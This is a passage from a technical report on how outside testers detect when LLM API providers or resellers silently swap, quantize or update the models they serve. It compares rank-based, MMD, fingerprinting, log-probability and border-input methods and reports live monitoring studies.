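3. The tester works out what share of the local answers score lower than the provider's, and breaks ties at random. If 94 of the 100 score lower and none tie, the result is 0.94.

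If the provider runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to rank anywhere among the local ones. Over 100 prompts, about ten results should fall between 0 and 0.1, about ten between 0.1 and 0.2, and so on. The Cramér–von Mises test, a standard statistical method, measures how far the results depart from that even spread.

The table shows how well this test and the MMD test detected quantized substitutes. Each figure is the power averaged over every possible share of substituted answers, from none to all. Both tests allowed a false-alarm rate of 5%, so a test that raised alarms at random at that rate would score 0.05.

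| Substitute | Rank-based test | MMD test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, 4-bit | 0.642 | 0.625 |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 0.586 | 0.500 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 4-bit | 0.392 | 0.214 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 8-bit | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.090 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.043 |

The rank-based test is better at detecting 4-bit versions, though only slightly for Llama. Both tests are nearly useless for detecting 8-bit versions of Mistral and Gemma. This is partly reassuring, because a change that hardly affects the answers may not matter much to users. But a hosting company could switch a model from 16 to 8 bits per weight, halving the memory it needs, with little risk that these tests would detect the change.

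When Zhu and colleagues tested live services, both the MMD test and the rank-based test found clear differences in Llama 3.2 3B at two companies, Nebius and Novita. Their results differed for Mistral 7B on Hugging Face, where the MMD test reported a difference in every trial and the rank-based test in only 19%. The cause was a missing space at the start of each answer, which shifted every later character by one position, so even identical sentences hardly matched. After the team restored the space, the MMD test's rate fell to 21%.

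### Honest providers also differ

Both tests assume that an honest provider runs the model exactly as the tester does. But providers choose their own temperatures, add system prompts and penalize repeated words, often without documenting it. *API-TAIL* (2026), by TokenRhythm Technologies, adjusted the alarm thresholds of the MMD and rank-based tests to allow for 16 to 19 legitimate configurations of each model. In trials with 200 short answers, neither test could then detect a provider that secretly used another model for 10% of requests.

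The comparison put the MMD test at a slight disadvantage by using two answers per prompt instead of the usual ten. But the test also failed in a separate trial with ten answers per prompt, even when a quarter of them came from a substitute.

The company's own test relies on the fact that a setting such as temperature affects all of a provider's answers, while occasional substitution makes a few of them very odd. The claimed model's weights give the probability of each token, from which the tester calculates how surprising an answer is:

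*z* = (surprise of the answer − expected surprise) / standard deviation

The tester finds the temperature at which the *z* values in the batch balance out to about zero. This removes most of the effect of legitimate settings. The tester then counts the answers with *z* above 3 and raises an alarm if there are more than the legitimate configurations would produce.

With 200 requests and 10% substitution, the test detected the substitute model at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups, and raised false alarms at most 6.9% of the time on 26 apparently honest endpoints. But in one set-up it never detected the substitute, an older Qwen model of the same size, even with twice as many requests. The false-alarm rate is also accurate only if those 26 endpoints were honest, which the company judged from documentation, provider data and a short check of their settings.

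### Testing resellers

Many people use models such as Claude and GPT through resellers, which are supposed to forward requests to the developer's API. Some resellers appear to send the requests elsewhere. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) describes one that charged OpenAI's full price for GPT-5 but returned answers that looked like those of GLM-4-9B, a cheap open model.

In October 2026, Miao, Huang and colleagues published a test of whether a reseller is serving the model it claims to, in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* The test uses five prompts that ask a model to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. Models differ in how often they choose each option, so these frequencies work as a fingerprint. The tester first sends each prompt 1,000 times to a trusted endpoint, usually the developer's own API, and stores the results. Each later check sends each prompt to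 the reseller 50 times and compares the frequencies with the stored ones. This gives one p-value per prompt, and the test combines the five so that one very clear difference can outweigh four unclear ones.

The team tested 16 models, with each posing as every other, for a total of 240 substitutions. The test clearly distinguished nearly all of them from honest service, including those between models of the same family. For the four models in the cost analysis, it made the right decision more than 99.5% of the time. A check cost between $0.003 and $0.048, and the stored reference cost between $0.06 and $0.96.

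These rates apply when the reseller uses the same settings as the reference. When the team changed only the settings, the test often rejected the correct model. It rejected the real DeepSeek Flash in at least 99% of checks when the model was instructed to answer directly or in a particular format. GPT-6 Sol failed every check under larger changes, such as a long added context or an instruction to prefer the last option. A reseller that adds its own system prompt could therefore fail the test while serving the model it advertises. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that the test can't identify the cause of a difference.

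The stored reference can also go out of date. If OpenAI updates the model behind an alias in November and the tester still uses October's answers, an honest reseller that forwards requests to the new version will fail the test. The tester should repeat the five prompts on the official API before accusing anyone. A dishonest reseller could pass the test by learning to recognize the five prompts and sending only those to the real model.

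### Closed models and saved answers

The rank-based test and *API-TAIL* work only for open models, because the tester needs the weights to score the answers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their leading models secret, so outsiders have no independent copy to compare with the service. A tester can use the official API as the reference when checking a reseller, but not when checking the developer.

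That leaves the service's own past. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, describe Stability Monitor, a system that sends an endpoint 800 short requests, saves the answers, and repeats this every few hours. It compares each new set with the first by a permutation test. The methods differ considerably in what they require:

| Test | Requests to the service | Needed for comparison | Works for closed models? |
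|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 500 per version for the first prime-number test | An old snapshot that is still available | Yes, until the developer retires it |
| Gao and colleagues | 200–250 per test, and thousands with repeats | Open weights or saved answers | With saved answers |
| Zhu and colleagues | 100 | Open weights and 10,000 local answers | No |
| *API-TAIL* | 200 | Open weights | No |
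| Miao and colleagues | 250 | 5,000 saved answers from a trusted endpoint | Yes, to check resellers |
| Leshin and colleagues | 800 each time | The endpoint's own saved answers | Yes |

Saved answers can show that a service has changed since a certain date, but not whether it matches the model described in the developer's system card. Testers must save the answers before the change, unless the developer still offers the old version. Some APIs return token probabilities, which allow cheaper checks, but many don't, and some contracts restrict testing.

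Collecting a good baseline can also be slow. Gao and colleagues aimed for 250 answers to each prompt within 24 hours, but limits on how fast they could send requests meant that some collections took weeks. They gathered one set of Groq's answers between 4 July and 8 August 2024, according to *Model Equality Testing*. If Groq had updated the model during that time, the set would have mixed answers from both versions.

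### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

A 5% false-alarm rate is reasonable for a test that someone runs once. If someone runs it every day on a service that never changes, and the results are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. The same problem arises when someone tests 30 services on the same day. A researcher who publishes only the alarm, and not the 29 results that showed no change, will make a chance result look like evidence of a real change.

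The simplest remedy is to divide the threshold by the number of tests. For 30 tests, each p-value must be below 0.17% instead of 5%. This keeps the overall risk of a false alarm at 5% or less, but it makes small changes harder to detect, and the tester must know the number of tests in advance.

Leshin and colleagues use e-values instead, which allow monitoring to continue indefinitely. An e-value works like the winnings of someone who bets $1 that the service has changed, at odds that are fair if it hasn't. Evidence of change increases the money and ordinary results reduce it. If nothing has changed, the chance of ever turning $1 into $20 is at most 5%, however long the betting continues. Small changes may take a while to detect. When the team switched the model family, version, serving software or precision on its own server, Stability Monitor raised an alarm at the next check. When the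 team lowered the temperature from 0.7 to 0.6, it took 18 checks to raise an alarm.

Better statistics reduce only the alarms that come from chance. In December 2025, Stability Monitor reported a change at Parasail, a hosting company. Parasail confirmed that a machine had failed and that the company had moved the model to another hardware provider. The alarm was correct, because the answers had changed, but a user who concluded that the model was new would have been wrong.

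## Continuous monitoring of model endpoints from a single token

Stability Monitor makes 800 requests per check, so monitoring hundreds of endpoints continuously would be expensive. Two cheaper methods use only the first token of a model's reply to a prompt as short as the letter "x". Their developers have run both on commercial endpoints and reported 45 suspected changes, but a public record directly confirms only one.

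### How log-probability tracking works

An ordinary answer shows only which token the software picked, but some APIs also return the probabilities of the leading candidate tokens as logarithms, where 0 means certainty, −0.7 means about 50% and −4.6 about 1%. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, use these figures to compare an endpoint with itself at two different times:

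1. The tester sends "x" and asks for one token of output, along with the log probabilities of the top candidates. Providers return between 5 and 20 of them.
2. The tester repeats the request several times in each of the two periods.
3. If a candidate is missing from one response, the tester gives it the lowest log probability in that response, because its real value can't be higher.
4. The tester averages each candidate's log probability within each period.
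5. The tester takes the absolute difference between each candidate's two averages, then the mean of those differences.

If *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the averages for candidate *i* in the two periods, and there are *n* candidates, the result is:

*S* = (1/*n*) Σᵢ |*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ|

Here is an example with three candidates and invented figures:

| Candidate for the first token | Average in May | Average in June | Difference |
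|---|---|---|---|
| "Hello" | −0.20 | −0.25 | 0.05 |
| "It" | −2.10 | −1.90 | 0.20 |
| "The" | −3.50 | −3.60 | 0.10 |

*S* is 0.35 / 3, or about 0.12. A permutation test then shows whether random regroupings of the same responses often give a difference that large.

The test is necessary because identical requests return slightly different log probabilities even when nobody has updated anything. Other users' requests affect how the chips round their sums, and successive requests may go to different chips. For two weeks in August 2025, GPT-4.1's log probabilities after "x" fluctuated around steady averages, so a tester who treated every difference as a change would have raised constant false alarms.

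A one-letter prompt is enough to detect a change because retraining or compressing a model typically alters all its weights, which shifts the next-token probabilities after almost any prompt. Longer prompts of up to 33 tokens improved the method's accuracy by only about one percentage point.

### Accuracy and cost on known changes

To find out how small a change the method can detect, the team built TinyChange, a benchmark of 58 altered copies of each of five open models. Some copies have between 1 and 512 extra steps of fine-tuning, some lack a fraction of their weights, and others contain random noise. The team used the copies to compare log-probability tracking with model equality testing and with a set of 100 multiple-choice algebra questions.

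The accuracy score in the table is the chance that a method gives a higher reading for an altered copy than for the original, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect method 1.0. The cost covers a year of hourly monitoring at GPT-4.1's prices.

| Method | Prompts | Accuracy | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | One letter, one token of output | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 100 questions, five tokens of output each | 0.878 | $332 |
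| Model equality testing | 25 prompts, 50 tokens of output each | 0.670 | $146 |

Tracking costs 14 cents because it sends one tiny request an hour, or 8,760 a year. It scored slightly higher in accuracy than the algebra questions, but the plausible ranges for the two scores overlap. Its advantage is much larger when the changes are slight. Tracking reliably detected the loss of one weight in 1,024, while the algebra questions reliably detected a change only when one in 16 was lost, and model equality testing only when half were lost.

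All three methods had trouble with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights alone. On the smallest model, one step of LoRA moved the weights about 3,000 times less than one step of ordinary fine-tuning.

The results may overstate how well tracking works. The five models have at most 8 billion parameters, far fewer than most leading chatbots. The team mixed its prompts with real conversations to imitate the noise of a busy server, but a commercial service may also spread requests over different kinds of hardware, which adds noise.

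### The first live study

Chauvin and colleagues then tracked 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months in 2025. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. The table adds up the observation time for each provider's endpoints, so two endpoints observed for six months each count as one endpoint-year.

| Provider | Endpoints | Endpoint-years | Suspected changes |
|---|---|---|---|
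| Chutes | 71 | 13.0 | 11 |
| Fireworks | 14 | 4.1 | 9 |
| Nebius | 36 | 8.2 | 7 |
| Lambda | 18 | 3.2 | 6 |
| Azure | 4 | 1.6 | 2 |
| Crusoe | 4 | 1.1 | 1 |
| xAI | 14 | 2.8 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 19 | 6.9 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic | 8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |

OpenAI's result is unlikely to be luck. At the study-wide average of 0.86 changes per endpoint-year, its 19 endpoints would have had about six changes. One of the two changes on Azure affected GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, so a model that is stable on its developer's own API can still change when another company sells it.

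Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models. Chauvin and colleagues point out that users might expect these models to be more stable, since the weights are public and fixed. But most of the endpoints in the study served open models, so the figure is less striking than it looks. OpenAI and xAI, which mainly serve closed models, had only 33 of the 189 endpoints. Two of the 37 also appear twice, once on a free endpoint and once on the paid endpoint for the same model.

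The team wrote to some of the providers in June and July 2025 about changes it had detected. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. None of them confirmed or denied a particular change.

### The alarm rule and what it leaves out

Outsiders have no list of real changes to a live service to check the alarms against, so the team couldn't measure its false-alarm rate and chose a very strict rule instead. Every hour it calculated *S* for the latest 24 responses and the 24 before them. It reported a change only if *S* was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint.

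An *S* of 1.0 means that a typical candidate has become about 2.7 times more or less likely. The difference of 0.12 in the example above would not count, even if it were certain. Most of the 37 changes are therefore probably real, but the study can't rule out smaller ones, including on OpenAI's endpoints. A single step of fine-tuning, which the method can detect in the laboratory, would almost certainly not trigger this alarm. Slow rollouts are also easy to miss, because if a provider moves its traffic to a new model over two weeks, each day looks much like the day before.

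How often a service appears to change can depend heavily on the rule used to detect changes. Leshin and colleagues compared hosts of the open model Kimi K2 in November 2025. Nearly every check of DeepInfra's endpoint registered a change, while checks of the endpoint run by Moonshot, the model's developer, registered none. DeepInfra is unlikely to have installed a new model every few hours. A rule that adjusts to each endpoint's usual variation would probably have raised few alarms for DeepInfra, but it would also have made a real update harder to detect.

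### OpenAI's own identifier

Monitoring would be simpler if providers sent a reliable version label with each answer. OpenAI's older API returns a field called "system_fingerprint", which is supposed to identify the set-up that handled the request. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, collected 69,600 of these labels between March and May 2026 by sending the same prompt with the same settings to six model names.

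No model name had a stable label. The most consistent, a GPT-4o snapshot from May 2024, returned 37 different labels in two months, and the alias "gpt-4.1" returned 223. For every name, the most common label appeared in less than a fifth of responses.

Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that even dated snapshots don't refer to one fixed system. That is true of the complete set-up, including hardware and serving software, but a new label doesn't show that the answers changed. The GPT-4o snapshot of August 2024 returned 129 labels in their study, yet log-probability tracking had found no change in it between June and December 2025. The studies cover different months, so they don't conflict, but they suggest that much of what the label records makes little difference to the output.

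The labels did help identify which snapshot the alias "gpt-4o" points to. The alias shared 121 labels with the August 2024 snapshot and none with the other two GPT-4o snapshots, which fits OpenAI's documentation. Researchers may not be able to repeat this check for long, because OpenAI has deprecated the label field and left it out of its newer API.

### Border inputs

Most endpoints don't return log probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues tried 710 working endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, and only 164 (23%) returned them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for the rest that needs only the output token. It relies on "border inputs", prompts for which two or more tokens tie as the most likely output.

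At a temperature of zero, the software should always pick the top-ranked token. But if two tokens tie, it sometimes picks one and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the model can put one of them ahead, and the software then picks that token every time.

The formula that turns scores into probabilities shows why ties are so sensitive. With only two candidates, the probability of the first is:

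*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*g* / *T*))

Here *g* is the first token's lead over the second, and *T* is the temperature. Suppose an update raises the first token's score by just 0.01:

| Temperature | Probability if the two were tied | Probability if the first led by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% → 50.2% | 73.1% → 73.3% |
| 0.1 | 50% → 52.5% | 99.995% → 99.996% |
| 0.01 | 50% → 73.1% | 100% → 100% |
| 0.001 | 50% → 99.995% | 100% → 100% |

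At a temperature of 1, nobody could detect the update from a few answers to either prompt. At a temperature near zero, the model's answers to the tied prompt go from an even split to almost always the same answer, while its answer to the other prompt doesn't change.

The paper proves a general version of this result. For two tokens, the strength of the signal compared with the random variation in the answers is:

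(signal / noise)² = *p*(1 − *p*) × *d*² / *T*²

where *d* is the small change in the lead. At a tie, *p*(1 − *p*) is always 0.25, so the ratio grows without limit as *T* approaches zero. Without a tie, *p*(1 − *p*) shrinks much faster than *T*², and the ratio falls to zero.

Exact ties are common in practice, though they ought to be almost impossible because two scores could differ by any amount. Chauvin and colleagues give two likely reasons. Computers store scores with limited precision, so two very close scores can round to the same number. Small variations between identical requests can also change which of two nearly tied scores is higher.

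The tester finds border inputs by trial and error, sending thousands of one-token prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeping those that produce more than one answer. The tester then sends each border input 50 times to record how often each answer appears. This setup cost less than half a cent per endpoint for the endpoints the team later monitored.

Border inputs rarely carry over from one model to another. If an input was a border input on one endpoint, its odds of being one on another company's endpoint for the same model were 2.4 times as high as for other inputs. For endpoints with different models, the ratio was 1.07, close to no relationship. Leshin and colleagues see this as a drawback because a tester may have to search again after every change, whereas Stability Monitor can keep its prompts. The extra search is a small inconvenience at these prices.

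### How many answers a check needs

Each later check sends five border inputs three times each. If nothing has changed and each input still has an even tie between two tokens, the second and third answers each match the first half the time, so all three agree with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

One prompt with three identical answers is therefore no evidence of a change. If five prompts are independent, the probability that at least one gives three identical answers is 1 − 0.75⁵, or 76%. The probability that all five do is only 0.25⁵, or about 0.001, so chance is a poor explanation if every tie seems to have broken at once.

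On an extended version of TinyChange with nine models, border inputs scored 0.9 for accuracy at $2.20 a year. Model equality testing, which the team had also adapted to a temperature of zero, scored 0.61 at a similar cost and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88. Log-probability tracking is still cheaper and somewhat more accurate where an API supports it.

### The second live study

The team looked for border inputs on 131 fairly cheap endpoints from 34 providers. It found at least one on 73% of them after trying 1,000 prompts, and on 76% after 2,000. The figure rises to 78% with endpoints that answer only after some reasoning, and that reasoning makes each request more expensive.

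Whether this method works depends on the host as well as the model. In an earlier search, the team found dozens of border inputs for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Anthropic's API, but none in nearly 15,000 requests to the same model on Amazon's Bedrock. The paper doesn't explain the difference. Customers using the model through Bedrock would need a different test.

That earlier search covered 93 endpoints, and the team monitored 53 of them once a day for 23 days in early 2026. Each day, the team measured how far the frequencies of the latest answers were from the original frequencies, on a scale from 0 (the same frequencies) to 1 (no answers in common). An endpoint counted as changed if its average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four more. Eight endpoints met this condition.

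Requiring several days on each side of a change makes a chance result very unlikely, but it excludes any change in the first or last few days. The rule probably also missed some small changes, because an even tie that breaks in favour of one of its two tokens gives a distance of about 0.5, right at the threshold. The rate of eight changes in 23 days looks much higher than in the first study, but the endpoints and alarm rules were different, so this doesn't show that providers had started to make changes more often.

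### Checking detections against changelogs

One of the eight alarms has a clear explanation. On 29 January 2026, Together AI announced in its *Changelog* that requests for the open model Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 would go to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. The announcement gives both the date and the cause of the change in that endpoint's border inputs.

Chauvin and colleagues suggest a possible explanation for two more alarms, which concerned DeepSeek-V3-0324 at Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. Together AI had redirected requests for that model to DeepSeek-V3.1 on 23 January, and the other two companies might have done the same. This is weak evidence, because one company's changelog doesn't record what its competitors did. The remaining five alarms have no public explanation.

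A match with a changelog shows that the method can detect a real change. Estimating how many changes it misses would require a longer list of announced changes on monitored endpoints and a count of those that raised no alarm. An alarm with no matching changelog entry doesn't prove a silent model update, since the provider may only have replaced some hardware.

The Mistral case also shows that a provider's description can leave a lot open. In *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, Chauvin calls the new model "entirely different" and says Together AI made the switch silently, though with a public announcement. Since the company gave a date and named both versions, the switch was not a silent update as defined here, but a programmer who didn't read the changelog could easily have missed it.

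Together AI's *Deprecations* allows the company to redirect requests after three days' notice if the new version is "materially the same model lineage". The company promises not to redirect them if behaviour differs greatly, because a silent redirect would be misleading. It classed the Mistral switch as a compatible upgrade, although the new model has about twice as many parameters. The alarm can't show whether that was fair, because border inputs react to tiny changes. Broken ties show that the model changed, but not that it now behaves very differently.

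The same page still lists the Mistral redirect as active, but also records that the company removed the replacement from its shared service on 25 February. Similarly, it lists requests for "DeepSeek-V3" as going to DeepSeek-V3.1, and records that the company removed that model on 14 May. A reader can't tell from the page what a request for either old name now returns, but a tester could send one and see whether an answer comes back.

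### What an alarm can't tell a tester

Neither method identifies the cause of a change. New weights, a different system prompt and a new type of chip can all alter the first token. In one alarm at Chutes, the probabilities stayed the same and only the text of the tokens changed, probably because of a superficial change to the software that converts tokens into text.

After an alarm, a tester can run a more informative test. Miao and colleagues store the answer frequencies of known models and find the model whose frequencies best match the new answers. In simulations, they could also estimate what share of requests a reseller was sending to a substitute model. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) similarly uses single-token answers to identify a model's family or check whether it is the model the provider claims. These methods help more when a provider has swapped one known model for another than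 when it has retrained the model or altered the system around it.

The size of an alarm is also a poor measure of harm. A hardware change that breaks every tie may not affect the quality of the answers. A short run of fine-tuning that weakens a model's refusals could matter a great deal, yet shift the probabilities after "x" only slightly. To measure harm, a tester has to prompt the model with relevant cases, such as dangerous requests or medical problems, and grade the answers.

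### Changes and services out of reach

Chauvin and colleagues argue that the vast majority of realistic changes should affect the first token. This is plausible for changes to the weights, but less so for changes to the system layer. The prompt "x" won't set off a filter for questions about biological weapons, and it wouldn't have triggered the router that sent emotional messages to another model in ChatGPT. A provider could rewrite either one without changing the monitor's results. The team itself gives the example of a setting that shortens answers at busy times but leaves their first token unchanged.

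Faults that affect only a few requests are also difficult to detect. The routing fault at Anthropic in August 2025 initially affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A monitor sending one request an hour would have received about one affected response every five days, even if routing had been random.

Some services block these methods. Reasoning models write many tokens before the visible answer, and if the provider hides them, the tester can't see the first one. This prevented the search for border inputs on two of Amazon's endpoints. In September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output for GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API. Each check is therefore more expensive, but 16 tokens still cost very little.

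At many providers, border inputs behaved differently at a temperature of exactly zero than at temperatures just above it, possibly because the software has separate rules for zero. A monitor that uses zero could therefore miss a change that affects everyone at ordinary settings. Neither method works as designed on GPT-6 Astra, because OpenAI doesn't return its token probabilities or let customers set the temperature.

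Both methods also need an API. The apps and websites that most people use add their own system prompts, tools and routing, and don't let users request a single token.

A provider could also treat test queries differently from other users' queries, so a steady result is only as reliable as the assumption that the provider treats them the same.

Chauvin wants providers to disclose every change to models or infrastructure and to return log probabilities, especially for open-weight models and closed models that are not among the most advanced. The exception for the most advanced models is reasonable because researchers have used such data to work out parts of a closed model's internal structure, and competitors could do the same. That risk doesn't apply to hosts of open-weight models, since anyone can already download the weights.
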